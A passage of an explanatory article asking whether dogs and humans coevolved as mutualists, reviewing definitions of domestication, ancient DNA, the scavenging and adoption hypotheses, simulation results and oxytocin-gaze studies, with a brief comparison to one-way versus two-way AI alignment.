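# Domestication as a two-way process: did humans and dogs adapt to each other, and what does it imply for AI alignment?

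## What it means to call domestication a coevolved mutualism

Domestication is the process by which a population of another species comes to live and evolve in dependence on people. Dogs, cattle, chickens and maize are all domesticated. According to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025), the relationships that archaeologists recognise as domestic all appeared within roughly the last 20,000 years. Researchers have argued for well over a century about what further conditions a population must meet to count as domesticated, and dogs are a good example of why they disagree.

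In one view of dog domestication, people caught wolves, tamed them, and chose which ones would breed until they had an animal that suited them. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance in the work of Charles Darwin* traces this way of thinking to the second half of the eighteenth century, when growing confidence in human intervention led people to interpret domestication as the domination of nature. By the second half of the nineteenth century, the defining feature of domestication was human control of reproduction, and many modern definitions keep it.

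In the other picture, the dog is a partner. Wolves may have begun the relationship themselves by feeding on leftovers near human camps (the scavenging hypothesis), and living with dogs also changed how people lived and perhaps their genes. Both pictures still have defenders. In *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common*, Brookshire (2025) asked scientists what "domestication" meant to them. The urban ecologist Chris Schell said he sees it as directed by humans, while the archaeobotanist Amy Bogaard described a relationship between species in which animals adapt to people and people can also change their ways to live better with animals.

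Researchers who see dogs and humans as partners often describe domestication, in ecological terms, as a coevolved mutualism. The term combines two claims, that both species benefited and that each caused the other to evolve, and either could be true without the other.

### Gain, harm and control

Biologists measure gain by fitness, which is success in leaving surviving descendants. Fitness differs from welfare, which is how well an individual's life goes for that individual. An example from Lord and colleagues shows the difference, though they use it for another purpose. By favouring deformed skeletons, dog breeders have created groups of dogs that rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help. As long as buyers want such dogs, the dogs' numbers can hold up, whatever their welfare.

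Ecologists sort relationships between species by the effect on each species' fitness. The supplement to *Evolving around humans*, by Lord, Larson and colleagues, lists five kinds, three of which matter here. A plus sign marks a gain in fitness, a minus sign a loss, and a zero no effect.

| Relationship | Fitness effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | +/+ | Fungus-farming ants and their fungus |
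| Commensalism | +/0 | House sparrows, on the usual view, living around people |
| Parasitism | +/− | Bed bugs feeding on people |

Each sign stands for a net effect. To determine it, a researcher has to compare how a lineage did with its partner to how it would have done without it, counting every way the partner affected it. Lord and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily do this for people and their domesticates (domesticated species or populations). Farming gave people more carbohydrate but also worse teeth and vitamin and mineral deficiencies. Measles most likely came from a virus of domestic cattle, and it infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived. So the sign on the human side can be uncertain even when a herd has fed a village for generations.

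The table does not show control, meaning who decides where the other party lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. Control varies separately from the signs. Flowering plants and their pollinators are in the +/+ row, as are leafcutter ants and their fungus, but only the ants manage their partner's whole existence. A parasite may control its host or merely feed on it. Control also does not require a plan. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture in ants* describes the ants as having domesticated their fungi unconsciously. Whether dogs and people both gained and which of them had control are therefore separate questions, and answering one would not settle the other.

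### What coevolution requires

Coevolution is evolutionary change in each of two species caused by the other. Two species can evolve in the same place and period without coevolving. For example, if farming gave both people and dogs more starch and both evolved to digest it, each would have adapted to the grain rather than to the other. To show coevolution in the strict sense, a researcher must find a heritable change in people that the animal caused. Lord and colleagues require slightly more, because the human change must respond to an evolutionary change in the animal, not merely to its presence.

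Fungus-farming ants are a strong case of coevolved mutualism because the ants and their fungi show matching changes that happened over a very long time. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* compares the genomes of seven ant species and the fungi they grow. The farming probably began 55 to 60 million years ago. Early on, the ants lost the ability to make arginine, an amino acid. The fungi lost a key part of an enzyme that breaks down lignin, the tough material in wood, and now make fewer enzymes for digesting carbohydrate.

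There is far less evidence of adaptation in people. At 25 years to a generation, 20,000 years is only about 800 human generations, and Lord and colleagues call it extremely difficult to detect selection in a long-lived species over so short a time. Their example of a possible human response is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which may have spread because of cattle and camels. They are more doubtful about the extra copies that some people carry of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, since some research puts the selection hundreds of thousands of years before farming. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats higher amylase in the saliva of some farming populations as arguably one of the last clear cases of human adaptation to crops, after critics challenged or disproved the other main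 ones. Specialists thus disagree about one of the best-known examples, and because both examples involve crops or milk animals, neither is evidence that people adapted to dogs.

### Rival definitions

Some definitions of domestication require mutual benefit and coevolution. In *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder defined it as a coevolutionary mutualism between domesticator and domesticate that lasts for many generations. Both partners benefit, but the relationship is unequal because one gains a significant degree of influence over the other's reproduction and care. Zeder distinguished domestication from management and agriculture, so people could manage a herd or sow a field without having domesticated anything.

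In *What is domestication?* (2022), the evolutionary biologist Michael Purugganan also calls domestication a coevolutionary process that grows out of a specialised mutualism, but his definition is more lopsided, because one species controls the other's fitness to obtain resources or services. The definition doesn't require human intention, so ants can be domesticators. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* similarly extends the idea to a fish and its invertebrate partner. Purugganan argues that people are not domesticated, because no other species shaped human traits by controlling human fitness. If he is right, the familiar claim that wheat or dogs "domesticated us" is false, even if they did change us.

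Charles Clement, who studies the domestication of Amazonian plants, objected that control is not a necessary part of domestication. Purugganan replied that his definition covers one particular kind of mutualism, distinguished by control. Neither clearly won the exchange, which Spengler and colleagues recount, because each had different cases in mind. Clement's later essay *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication* argues more broadly that universal definitions hide both human agency and cultural variety, drawing on what some Amazonian Indigenous peoples say about their dealings with other species.

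Lord and colleagues define domestication as the evolution of a non-human population in response to an anthropogenic niche, an environment that human activity creates. Their definition requires neither mutualism nor human control. A population is domestic once it cannot sustain itself outside that niche. They place populations along a spectrum, from those that thrive only where people are absent to "obligate synanthropes", which cannot last without people. Dogs as a population are at the dependent end, but between 76 and 83 per cent of them live outside direct human control, so a definition that required control would exclude most dogs. Australia's dingoes are the exception, because they descended from domestic dogs but evolved to live without people.

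More oddly, the definition counts bed bugs as domestic but not horses, because horse populations can sustain themselves without people. Patrick Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that house cats depend on people in Europe but thrive in the wild in Australia, so a population could become "domestic" or stop being so through a change of surroundings, without evolving. This is a real problem for a definition that presents domestication as an evolutionary process, and Lord and colleagues partly concede it when they write of domestication through translocation. Kohl returns to Darwin and proposes that a population is under domestication if it provides a service or resource to people and evolves to provide more of it. But he agrees with his opponents that the definition should not include mutualism or coevolution.

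A species can depend on humans without benefiting them. The bed bug, for example, depends on human structures but is a parasite of the people in them. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, overlook this when they complain that Lord and colleagues have renamed what ecologists already call obligate mutualism, a mutualism that a species cannot do without.

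Spengler and colleagues had by then made the most general argument about all these definitions, that their wording influences the research. They compared some fifty published definitions, from Francis Galton's in 1865 to dictionary entries, and identified nine recurring conditions, such as benefit to humans, benefit to the other organism, control, ownership and intention. They kept only two, that the change is heritable and that it happens across a population. They define domestication as a change over time in a population's heritable traits as a result of interactions with humans. They also object to the active verb, because "Ancient people domesticated wheat" suggests a quick and deliberate act, while "wheat evolved traits of domestication" leaves speed and purpose open. As evidence of bias, they cite the history of the field, where ideas of deliberate invention gained and lost support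 as much because of scholars' moral commitments as because of the finds. They accept that their definition is broad enough to include garden weeds, birds at a feeder and perhaps people themselves.

The same warning applies to definitions that favour the partner picture. If domestication means a coevolutionary mutualism, then calling the dog domesticated asserts that dogs and people both benefited and both evolved, before anyone has examined the bones or genes. The definitions proposed by Lord and colleagues, Spengler, and Kohl leave both claims to be tested.

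### Four questions of fact

Whether the domestication of dogs, or of any other animal, was a coevolved mutualism depends on whether the animal changed because of people, whether people changed because of the animal, whether both benefited, and who controlled the terms of the relationship.

Evidence that domestication changed the animal has to concern heritable traits, because taming a wolf happens within one lifetime and does not pass to its pups. Rearing wolves and dogs in the same way and seeing what differences remain is therefore a better test than comparing a pet with a wild animal. Dated bones and ancient DNA can show when a difference arose. Both methods are limited because the ancestor is extinct. As Lord and colleagues point out, a living wild population has evolved for just as long as the domestic one and may be a poor stand-in for the ancestor. Even using several methods together,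 researchers have not settled whether some early canid remains came from wolves or dogs. Kohl replies that missing ancestors are a problem throughout evolutionary biology, which is fair, but it does not make those remains easier to classify.

Dogs can change humans in several ways, but only genetic change is coevolution in the strict sense. An owner's mood or hormones may shift during an hour with a dog. A people may also alter its customs because it keeps dogs. Some writers call that coevolution too, though Lord and colleagues mention "codevelopment" as a clearer word. Customs can cause genetic change, as when dairying favours people who can digest milk, and researchers call this gene–culture coevolution. To settle whether dogs changed humans genetically, one would want a genetic variant that became common after dogs arrived, in populations that lived closely with them but not in similar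 populations that did not, and a mechanism by which living with dogs favoured it. Without the mechanism, a farming diet or a new disease could explain the pattern equally well.

Testing whether humans and dogs both gained in net fitness requires comparing human groups that had dogs with similar groups that did not, and the descendants of wolves that took up with people with those of wolves that stayed away. The comparison must include costs such as bites, shared diseases and the food that dogs eat. Welfare needs separate evidence on health, fear, pain and length of life. The word "domesticated" does not by itself show that both species benefited. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* treats it as an open question whether domestication is generally mutualistic, and whether species always benefit from it.

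Researchers can judge how far humans control a living population by observing who chooses mates, who provides food, who kills, and whether the animals can leave. For past populations, they look for signs of confinement, selective killing or managed breeding, and the degree of control may differ from one millennium to the next. The present can be a misleading guide to the past. Nearly every chicken alive today is raised for food, but red junglefowl came to people because dry rice farming attracted them, and more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate the birds. Evidence of control would also not settle its moral character. Vinciane Despret, Donna Haraway and Jocelyne Porcher, theorists discussed in *Animal Domestication, World History and Multispecies Relations* (2026), all reject the idea that domestication is necessarily domination.

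The same questions matter in a dispute over AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. On the one-way view, human goals are given and developers must fit the system to them, much as breeders fit a dog to a job. On the two-way view, which its supporters also call bidirectional, relational or symbiotic, people and AI systems must adapt to each other. Anyone who cites the dog as a precedent for two-way alignment needs to know whether people evolved in response to dogs, whether both species benefited, and who controlled the process. It is harder to say what it would mean for an AI system to benefit, since it leaves no descendants in the ordinary sense and may have no welfare. Control is also more complicated, because the company that trains the system and the person who uses it may want different things.

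## How wolves became dogs: bones, ancient DNA and simulations

The oldest dog confirmed by its genome died about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in central Turkey. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes it and a dog from Gough's Cave in England that lived about 14,300 years ago. Before that paper, the oldest dogs with firm genetic evidence came from Veretye in north-west Russia and were about 10,900 years old. The Pınarbaşı dog was a female puppy that probably looked like a small wolf, according to The Straits Times' *Oldest dog DNA suggests 16,000 years of human companionship*. She lived among hunter-gatherers, thousands of years before anyone kept livestock.

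### Dogs that turned out to be wolves

Archaeologists had claimed much older dogs, mostly because of the shape of the bones. A skull from Goyet Cave in Belgium, about 34,000 years old, is small and short-faced, as dogs' skulls usually are. Archaeologists used similar reasoning to identify supposed dogs from about 33,000 years ago at Razboinichya Cave in the Altai mountains, 28,500 years ago at Předmostí in Czechia, and 17,600 years ago at Eliseevichi in western Russia. Marsh and colleagues recount that genomes place all these animals in wolf populations that are now extinct. Dogs that had just diverged from wolves may have had no distinctive skeleton, and some wolves evidently looked like dogs.

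Older accounts of the relationship therefore need careful reading. In a 2018 review of books about dogs, The New York Review of Books treated 30,000 years of companionship as settled. It cited the Goyet skull and footprints in Chauvet Cave in France, where a child and a canid walked about 26,000 years ago. Footprints alone cannot show whether the animal was a dog, a tame wolf, or a wild wolf that came through on another day.

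Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of early remains, published as *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*. They sampled 216 canid remains, at least 181 of them from pre-farming Europe. Very little of the DNA in most of the early bones came from the animal itself, so the team used molecular baits to pull out fragments covering 486,547 chosen positions in the genome. They measured how much ancestry each animal shared with a modern Basenji, an African dog breed, compared with a wolf. About 500 readable positions were enough to tell a dog from a wolf, and the team could classify 141 of the 216 remains.

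The results pointed to wolves at the oldest sites. At Kesslerloch, a cave in Switzerland, 62 of the identifiable bones came from wolves and one from a dog that lived about 14,200 years ago (some of the bones may belong to the same animal). Another Goyet canid, only 13,700 years old, was also a wolf, although it had seemed a good candidate for an early dog because it was small and had red stains and marks of human handling. Eight remains from Ice Age sites showed dog ancestry, but in each case either the bones had entered the site thousands of years later or modern dog DNA had contaminated the sample.

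This method identifies only members of the lineage that led to living dogs. Bergström and colleagues point out that it cannot rule out that people tamed some of the animals classed as wolves, or even domesticated them separately. If hunters had reared wolves for a few generations and then lost them, the animals' bones would be classed as wolf bones. Ancient DNA can therefore show that the dog lineage existed by a certain date, but it is little evidence of how any wolf in that lineage behaved towards people, or which species first approached the other.

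Where dogs were domesticated is also uncertain. Dogs are genetically closer to ancient wolves from eastern Eurasia than to the wolves that lived in Europe at the end of the Ice Age, and some dogs also have ancestry from a source related to the wolves of south-west Asia. The Kesslerloch dog shares ancestry with later dogs around the world, so it cannot have come from a wholly separate domestication in Europe. The best early sites may therefore be places where dogs arrived rather than where they originated. The Straits Times quoted Pontus Skoglund, a geneticist who worked on the larger survey, as saying that a "genetic abyss" still separates dogs from wolves.

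### Shared graves and shared food

The earliest dogs in the record already lived with several different peoples. Marsh and colleagues compared mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the maternal line, and found that the dogs from Pınarbaşı in Turkey and Gough's Cave in England belonged to the same group as early canids from Germany, Switzerland and Italy. The people at these sites belonged to three populations with different ancestry and tools. Yet the Turkish and English dogs shared a maternal ancestor only about 16,900 years ago, and were more alike than the people they lived with.

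Marsh and colleagues think the dogs spread with an expanding hunter-gatherer culture, the Epigravettian, roughly 16,000 years ago. The people at Gough's Cave belonged to a different culture, the Magdalenian, and show no Epigravettian ancestry. They may therefore have obtained dogs from their neighbours while having few or no children with them. Because the evidence comes from so few early dogs, the team cannot rule out some other exchange network.

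Over the longer run, dogs and people usually moved together. Across 35 sites dating from the late Ice Age to the Middle Ages, Marsh and colleagues compared how similar the human populations were to one another with how similar their dogs were. After allowing for distance and date, they found a correlation of about 0.40, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. They describe this as shared evolutionary history, but the correlation would look the same if people had simply taken their dogs along when they moved and neither species had adapted to the other.

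People also treated dead dogs much as they treated their own dead. At Gough's Cave they shaped human skulls into cups and engraved human bones, which archaeologists interpret as signs of funerary cannibalism. Someone there also pierced a dog's jaw after it died. At Pınarbaşı people buried newborn and young dogs in the same part of the site as human bodies. At Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, people buried a young dog with two humans about 14,300 years ago. *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (Serpell, 2021) discusses an analysis of that dog's teeth, which found signs of repeated severe illness, probably distemper, over at least six weeks. Distemper usually kills untended animals, so the analysts concluded that somebody had nursed the puppy while it was of no practical use.

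The nursing is better evidence of attachment than the burial. In Jordan, between 17,000 and 14,000 years ago, people buried a fox with two humans, and the excavators interpreted the fox as a companion. Foxes did not become a domestic species there, so a burial can show affection for one animal without showing that its population had begun to evolve in dependence on people.

Diet is an even less certain guide. Carbon and nitrogen isotopes in bone preserve a rough record of what an animal ate. At Gough's Cave, Marsh and colleagues found that the dog and the people ate a similarly mixed diet, but so did a wolf from the same cave. Either wolves and dogs did not yet eat very differently, or that wolf also lived close to people. At Pınarbaşı, the isotopes in newborn puppies' bones mainly reflect what their mothers ate. The values differ from those of the people there but indicate food from water.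 The inhabitants caught small freshwater fish, probably with nets, so dogs were probably eating part of the catch. Isotopes cannot show whether people gave the dogs fish or the dogs took it from a heap.

The genomes also show that dogs in western Eurasia acquired little or no wolf ancestry in more than 15,000 years of sharing the region with wolves, apart from some mixing in the Near East more than 7,000 years ago. Pigs and cattle, by contrast, interbred extensively with wild boar and aurochs after farmers brought them to Europe. Something had therefore largely stopped dogs and wolves from interbreeding by the end of the Ice Age, and any account of how domestication began has to explain what it was.

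### The scavenging hypothesis

In *Dogs* (2001), the biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger gave the best-known modern version of the scavenging hypothesis. In their account, people settle and leave edible waste nearby, and some wolves come to eat it. Wolves differ in their flight distance, which is how close a person can come before the animal runs. Those that run later and less often get more to eat, so they leave more surviving pups. If flight distance is partly heritable, the wolves around the settlement become tamer over many generations than wolves elsewhere.

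Up to this point in the account, people have only tolerated the wolves. Then they notice that the animals warn of strangers or are good at tracking game. They feed and protect the useful ones, and artificial selection begins. The Coppingers based this account partly on the free-roaming dogs that live around waste dumps in Africa and Latin America. Serpell traces it further back, to a fable by the animal behaviourist Konrad Lorenz in *Man Meets Dog* in the 1950s.

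Serpell rejects the hypothesis, chiefly because he doubts that there was enough food. Estimates for the coldest part of the last Ice Age put the human population at 2 to 12 people per 100 square kilometres, with fewer than 30,000 in all of Europe. At those densities, a band of 25 people would have moved around within a territory of about 200 to 1,250 square kilometres. Serpell cites a figure of 6 to 7 pounds (about 3 kilograms) of high-protein food a day for a wolf to breed successfully. Larger and more permanent settlements came too late to explain a dog at Pınarbaşı. The great heaps of mammoth bones at some sites in central and eastern Europe are a possible exception, but archaeologists disagree about whether they are the remains of successful hunts or bones that people collected to build shelters. Today's dump dogs are a poor comparison because they live around dense towns, and many of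 their populations would struggle without owned dogs joining them.

Hunters may also have left fewer animal remains lying around than the hypothesis requires. Many recent hunter-gatherers dispose of remains carefully. The Koyukon of Alaska, for example, believe that wasting meat or letting scavengers defile it offends the animal's protective spirit and brings bad luck or illness. This is suggestive, but the Koyukon are far removed in place and time from the hunters of Eurasia 20,000 years ago, and Serpell concedes that recent peoples may be poor models for ancient ones.

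He also doubts that parents would have tolerated bold wolves around a camp. A wolf can lose its fear of people without forming a bond with them. Between 1987 and 2000, four healthy wolves that had grown used to campers' food attacked people five times in Algonquin Park in Canada. On Fraser Island in Australia, authorities recorded 279 hostile encounters with dingoes between 1996 and 2001, and two dingoes killed a nine-year-old boy. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries.

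The evidence about danger is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. Serpell defends the adoption hypothesis by arguing that modern wolves are a bad guide to Ice Age wolves, because thousands of years of persecution by herders have probably made them warier and more reactive. If so, modern wolves are also an uncertain guide to how Ice Age wolves behaved near a camp. The argument about food is harder to dismiss, since it depends on how many people there were and how much a wolf eats.

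### The adoption hypothesis

Serpell prefers the idea that people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them. Francis Galton proposed this in 1865, after collecting travellers' reports of pet-keeping around the world. Most of the pups would have died or left, or people would have driven them away once they grew up. A few friendlier ones would have stayed and bred, and their pups would have inherited some of that friendliness. People only needed to like rearing young animals, without foreseeing that this would produce dogs. Serpell suspects this liking is a by-product of the human habit of caring for one another's children.

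The hypothesis that people adopted wolf pups explains dogs' later roles better than scavenging does. Hunting, herding and guarding all require an animal that bonds with people, and wolves do so easily only when very young. Under natural conditions this period runs from about one to three weeks of age, when pups still depend on milk. People can provide that milk, since observers have recorded hunter-gatherer women breastfeeding the pups of wild canids. In the late eighteenth century, the explorer Samuel Hearne described Indigenous people in northern North America who took wolf pups from dens, played with them, sometimes painted the pups' faces with red ochre, and put them back.

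Those records show that people can do this, but not that anyone did it in the Ice Age. The hypothesis has other weaknesses too. Pet-keeping is widespread among recent hunter-gatherers, yet domestication happened in few places and to few species. Hand-reared wolves can be difficult as adults, and some challenge even the people who raised them. An adult wolf also eats a lot and can leave and mate with a wild wolf. If it does, its pups are no more dog-like than any others, and the next generation of people must start again.

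### Surplus meat in Ice Age winters

*Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters* (Lahtinen, Clinnick and colleagues, 2021) offers one answer to the feeding problem. Wolves and people hunted the same large animals but cannot use the meat equally well. People can get only about 20 per cent of their energy from protein, although Arctic hunter-gatherers reach about 45 per cent in some seasons. Beyond their limit, lean meat makes people ill and can kill them, while wolves can live on it for months. In an Ice Age winter, with few plants to eat and game at its leanest, hunters would have run short of fat while they still had protein left over.

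Lahtinen and colleagues estimated the leftover by supposing that people ate all the fat in an animal and just enough protein to supply 45 per cent of their energy, with the fat supplying the other 55 per cent. Protein gives 17 kilojoules per gram and fat gives 38, so for every 100 grams of dry animal:

surplus energy = (17 × grams of protein) − (38 × grams of fat × 45/55)

Suppose 100 grams of a dried carcass contain 80 grams of protein and 15 grams of fat. The protein holds 1,360 kilojoules and the fat 570. If people can get at most 45 per cent of their energy from protein, they could use 570 × 45/55, or about 466 kilojoules, of the protein, leaving about 894 for a wolf. Under the stricter 20 per cent limit they could use only about 143. At the 45 per cent limit, there is a surplus unless the animal has less than about 1.8 grams of protein for each gram of fat. Lahtinen and colleagues found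 a surplus in every group of wolves' main prey except the weasel family.

The calculation shows that a family could have fed a wolf in winter with little loss to itself. It does not show how many animals people killed, so we cannot use it to work out how many wolves the leftovers could have fed. It also does not clearly favour adoption. Lahtinen and colleagues suggest that people fed the surplus to captive wolves, but wild wolves could equally have eaten what hunters left at a kill, unless customs like those of the Koyukon prevented it.

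Some of their supporting evidence has also weakened. They argued that early dog remains all came from cold regions, and that isotopes from Palaeolithic canids in Belgium, Ukraine and Russia showed that early dogs ate differently from people. Genomes have since shown that several supposed early dogs from Belgium and Russia were wolves, and the dog from Gough's Cave ate much as people did. These corrections don't affect the arithmetic, which depends on the composition of game and the limits of human digestion.

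### Dingoes and island wolves

Australia is the best place to see what happens when hunter-gatherers regularly raise wild canids. People have lived there for at least 50,000 years, but seafarers brought the dingo much later. Its oldest securely dated bones are between about 3,100 and 3,350 years old. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (Brumm, Germonpré and Koungoulos, 2023) reviews how Aboriginal people treated dingoes. Many groups raided wild dens, eating some pups and raising others for companionship, protection and warmth. The Pitjantjatjara of central Australia organised midwinter expeditions to raid dens, timing them by the rising of the Pleiades.

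Yet most authorities agree that Aboriginal people did not deliberately control the breeding of these "camp dingoes", which commonly returned to the wild as adults. As Serpell points out, people could always fetch new pups, so they had little reason to keep a hungry adult. The case supports the claim that mobile foragers could routinely rear wild canids, but it also shows that they could do so for a very long time without creating a separate domestic population. Because dingoes descend from domestic dogs, their pups may have been easier to raise than Ice Age wolf pups.

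Advocates of adoption have proposed several ways tame wolves might have become a separate breeding population. Mietje Germonpré and her colleagues suggest that people tied up or muzzled adult females and killed them after their first litter, keeping the pups. David Mech and Luc Janssens propose instead that people kept only peaceable adults and fed them regularly, so that tame wolves paired up, denned near the camp and drove wild wolves away. This would require the wolves to reuse their dens and the people to return to the same place each year. Brumm and colleagues note that there is no close parallel in hunter-gatherer life.

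In the version Brumm and colleagues propose, tame wolves leave as adults to breed, and would have settled between the camp and the territories of wholly wild wolves. If people took most of their pups from these nearby dens, the pups would increasingly have descended from wolves that people had already selected for tameness. As an example of suitable conditions, Brumm and colleagues point to seasonal gatherings at mammoth-hunting sites in central Europe, which brought many people together just as wolves were giving birth, though they don't claim that dogs originated there. The proposal draws on both hypotheses, since the wolves live freely beside people while people select among their pups.

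Two wolves found in a cave on Stora Karlsö, a Swedish island of 2.5 square kilometres in the Baltic, may be evidence that people kept wolves that never became dogs. Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2025) examined the animals' bones and DNA in *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* and found that they lived 3,000 to 5,000 years ago and had no dog ancestry. The island has no native land mammals, and the wolves ate seal and fish, as the people who used the island did, according to the Francis Crick Institute's *Ancient wolves on remote Baltic Sea island reveal link to prehistoric humans* (2025).

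According to the abstract of *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island*, the two wolves were also small and had less genetic diversity than 72 other ancient wolves, about as little as dogs. One had an advanced disease that probably limited its movement. The researchers think people brought the wolves to the island and possibly controlled them, but they allow other explanations. Janssens and Mech, who accept that people raised wolves in the Ice Age, argued that these two more likely reached the island on their own. The original team, Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues, answered in June 2026 in *Reply to Janssens and Mech*.

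Even if people kept these wolves, they did so more than 10,000 years after the Pınarbaşı puppy died, so the wolves cannot be ancestors of the first dogs. They would show that people could manage wolves on an island that the animals could not easily leave, which is easier than keeping wolves apart from their wild relatives on the Eurasian mainland.

### A simulated wolf population

Another objection to the scavenging hypothesis is that natural selection could not have produced a separate tame population quickly enough. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* with an agent-based model, a computer simulation that follows individuals according to fixed rules. Each run covers 15,000 years in one-year steps and starts with 500 canids and enough food for 500. Each animal has an age, a sex and one trait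 that can evolve, its tolerance of humans, scored from 0 to 1. Most animals start near the wolf-like end, around 0.1.

Every year each animal needs one unit of food, either wild food or scraps from people. The animals compete for scraps first. More tolerant animals tend to get an earlier try, and an animal's chance of success equals its tolerance. Those still hungry then hunt wild food, with a chance of success of 1 minus their tolerance. Any animal that ends the year unfed starves.

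The rules put animals with intermediate tolerance at a disadvantage. An animal with a tolerance of 0.5 that tries both foods fails at both 25 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for an animal with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.9. Scraps are limited, though, and many animals never get to try them. In half the runs, scraps make up a constant 15 per cent of the food, enough for about 75 animals at the start. In the other half, their share rises steadily from zero to 30 per cent.

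Survivors at least two years old can breed. Pups usually get a tolerance between those of their parents, with a little random variation, but one pup in a hundred gets a completely random value. Females mate with any available male in some runs, while in others they choose only among males whose tolerance is within 0.2 of their own and favour the closest matches. Every ten years a statistical test checks whether the population has split into distinct groups by tolerance. Elzinga and colleagues counted a split only if it lasted at least 1,500 years.

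With random mating, no run produced a split. With a preference for similar mates, the results were:

| With mate preference | Constant scraps | Rising scraps | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a lasting split, default settings | 66.2% | 82.2% | 74.2% |
| Median years until the split, default settings | 6,850 | 8,976 | 8,030 |
| Runs with a lasting split, wider range of settings | 3.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

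Elzinga and colleagues conclude that shortage of time alone is not a reason to reject the scavenging hypothesis. This limited claim requires only that a split can happen in time under plausible rules. The percentages are not probabilities that wolves domesticated themselves, because the default settings are one choice among many and the 6.7 per cent depends on the range of values the team tried, which included simulations where scraps never exceeded about 1 per cent of the food.

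The share of the food supply that came from scraps was among the strongest influences on whether, how soon and how firmly the population split. Elzinga and colleagues accept that there may be substantial merit to the objection that people left too little waste. At Serpell's figure for how much a breeding wolf eats, 75 animals would need more than 200 kilograms of food a day. The model doesn't represent geography or people, so it can't be used to estimate how many camps that would take.

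The model's need for mate preference is a second weak point, because nobody has shown that Ice Age wolves chose mates by their attitude to humans. But the model may understate how likely a split is under random mating, where its result was zero. It lets every female meet every male, whereas wolves living near a camp would mostly have met one another. Elzinga and colleagues acknowledge that separation in space might make a split more likely. It could also make one less likely, since tameness would have little value where scraps were scarce. The genomes from Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave show that a breeding barrier did arise, but they would look the same whether wolves chose one another, lived in different places, or had owners who kept them apart.

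The simulation also leaves out the risk that people will kill tolerant wolves, so it doesn't address Serpell's argument about danger. It has no wolf packs or pup-raising, so it can't compare scavenging with adoption. It makes the scavenging route more credible but doesn't show that wolves took it.

### Who began it and who changed

If wolves began the relationship, people were at first only a source of food. In the Coppingers' account, wolves let people come closer before fleeing as the generations passed, while people's behavior stayed the same. Ecologists would call this commensalism rather than mutualism. Elzinga and colleagues' simulation makes the same assumption in an extreme form, since the only thing that can change on the human side is the amount of food.

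In *The First Domestication* (reviewed in The New York Review of Books in 2018), Raymond Pierotti and Brandy Fogg make the much stronger claim that wolves and humans shaped each other so deeply that early canids invented important parts of human social life and ethics. They draw on Indigenous North American traditions of wolves and humans sharing food. In their account, a pregnant, low-ranking wolf dens beside a human camp, a woman feeds her, and the pups grow up among people. This account could be right even if the claim about ethics is wrong, because how domestication began doesn't determine how much it changed people. Wolves might have chosen to live beside people without changing human behaviour, and people who stole pups from dens might have changed a great deal as they learned to live with them.

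The reviewer doubted that anyone could assess the claim without knowing how people lived without dogs, and suggested Aboriginal Tasmanians as a comparison. Dingoes never reached Tasmania. Mainland Australia may offer a better test because people lived there without canids for tens of thousands of years and then with dingoes for about three thousand. Archaeologists could look for changes in hunting, settlement or burial after dingoes arrived. They would still have to separate their effects from everything else that changed at the time, and a new custom would not show that people had changed genetically.

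## Gaze and oxytocin experiments with dogs, wolves and robots

Researchers have studied living pairs of dogs and people because bones and genomes do not preserve how the two interact. Much of this work measures oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonding in mammals. In 2015 a Japanese team led by Miho Nagasawa proposed that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by gazing at each other, and that this may have helped the bond between the two species to coevolve.

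### The proposed loop

In the team's account, when a dog looks at its owner, the owner's oxytocin rises. The owner then strokes the dog and talks to it more, which raises the dog's oxytocin. This makes the dog look at its owner more, and the cycle repeats. Something similar seems to happen in human families. *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) cites research in which giving parents oxytocin made them more affectionate, with parallel effects in their infants.

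*Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, 24 women and 6 men each spent 30 minutes with their own dog. The dogs were of various breeds and ages, and half were male. The team measured oxytocin in the urine of dog and owner before and after the session, and recorded how long the dog looked at its owner and how much the owner touched and talked to it. They did the same with 11 wolves and the people who had hand-raised them.

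The team sorted the dogs into a long-gaze and a short-gaze group. Oxytocin rose in the long-gaze dogs and their owners, stayed level in the short-gaze pairs, and did not rise in the wolves or their owners. Among the dogs, longer gazes were associated with larger rises in the owner (a correlation of 0.53), and the dog's rise was correlated with the owner's. The team found neither correlation in the wolves.

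The second experiment tested whether a change in the dog could cause a change in the owner. The team sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into the noses of a new group of dogs before each dog met its owner. After oxytocin, female dogs gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose although they had received none. The team did not find this with male dogs. The second experiment is better evidence of cause than the first because the team changed the dogs' oxytocin directly. But it involved no wolves, so it can't show that the response arose during domestication.

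### Eleven wolves

That claim depends on the first experiment's comparison between dogs and wolves. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in a commentary, also titled *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, and concluded that the comparison was too weak to support the claim.

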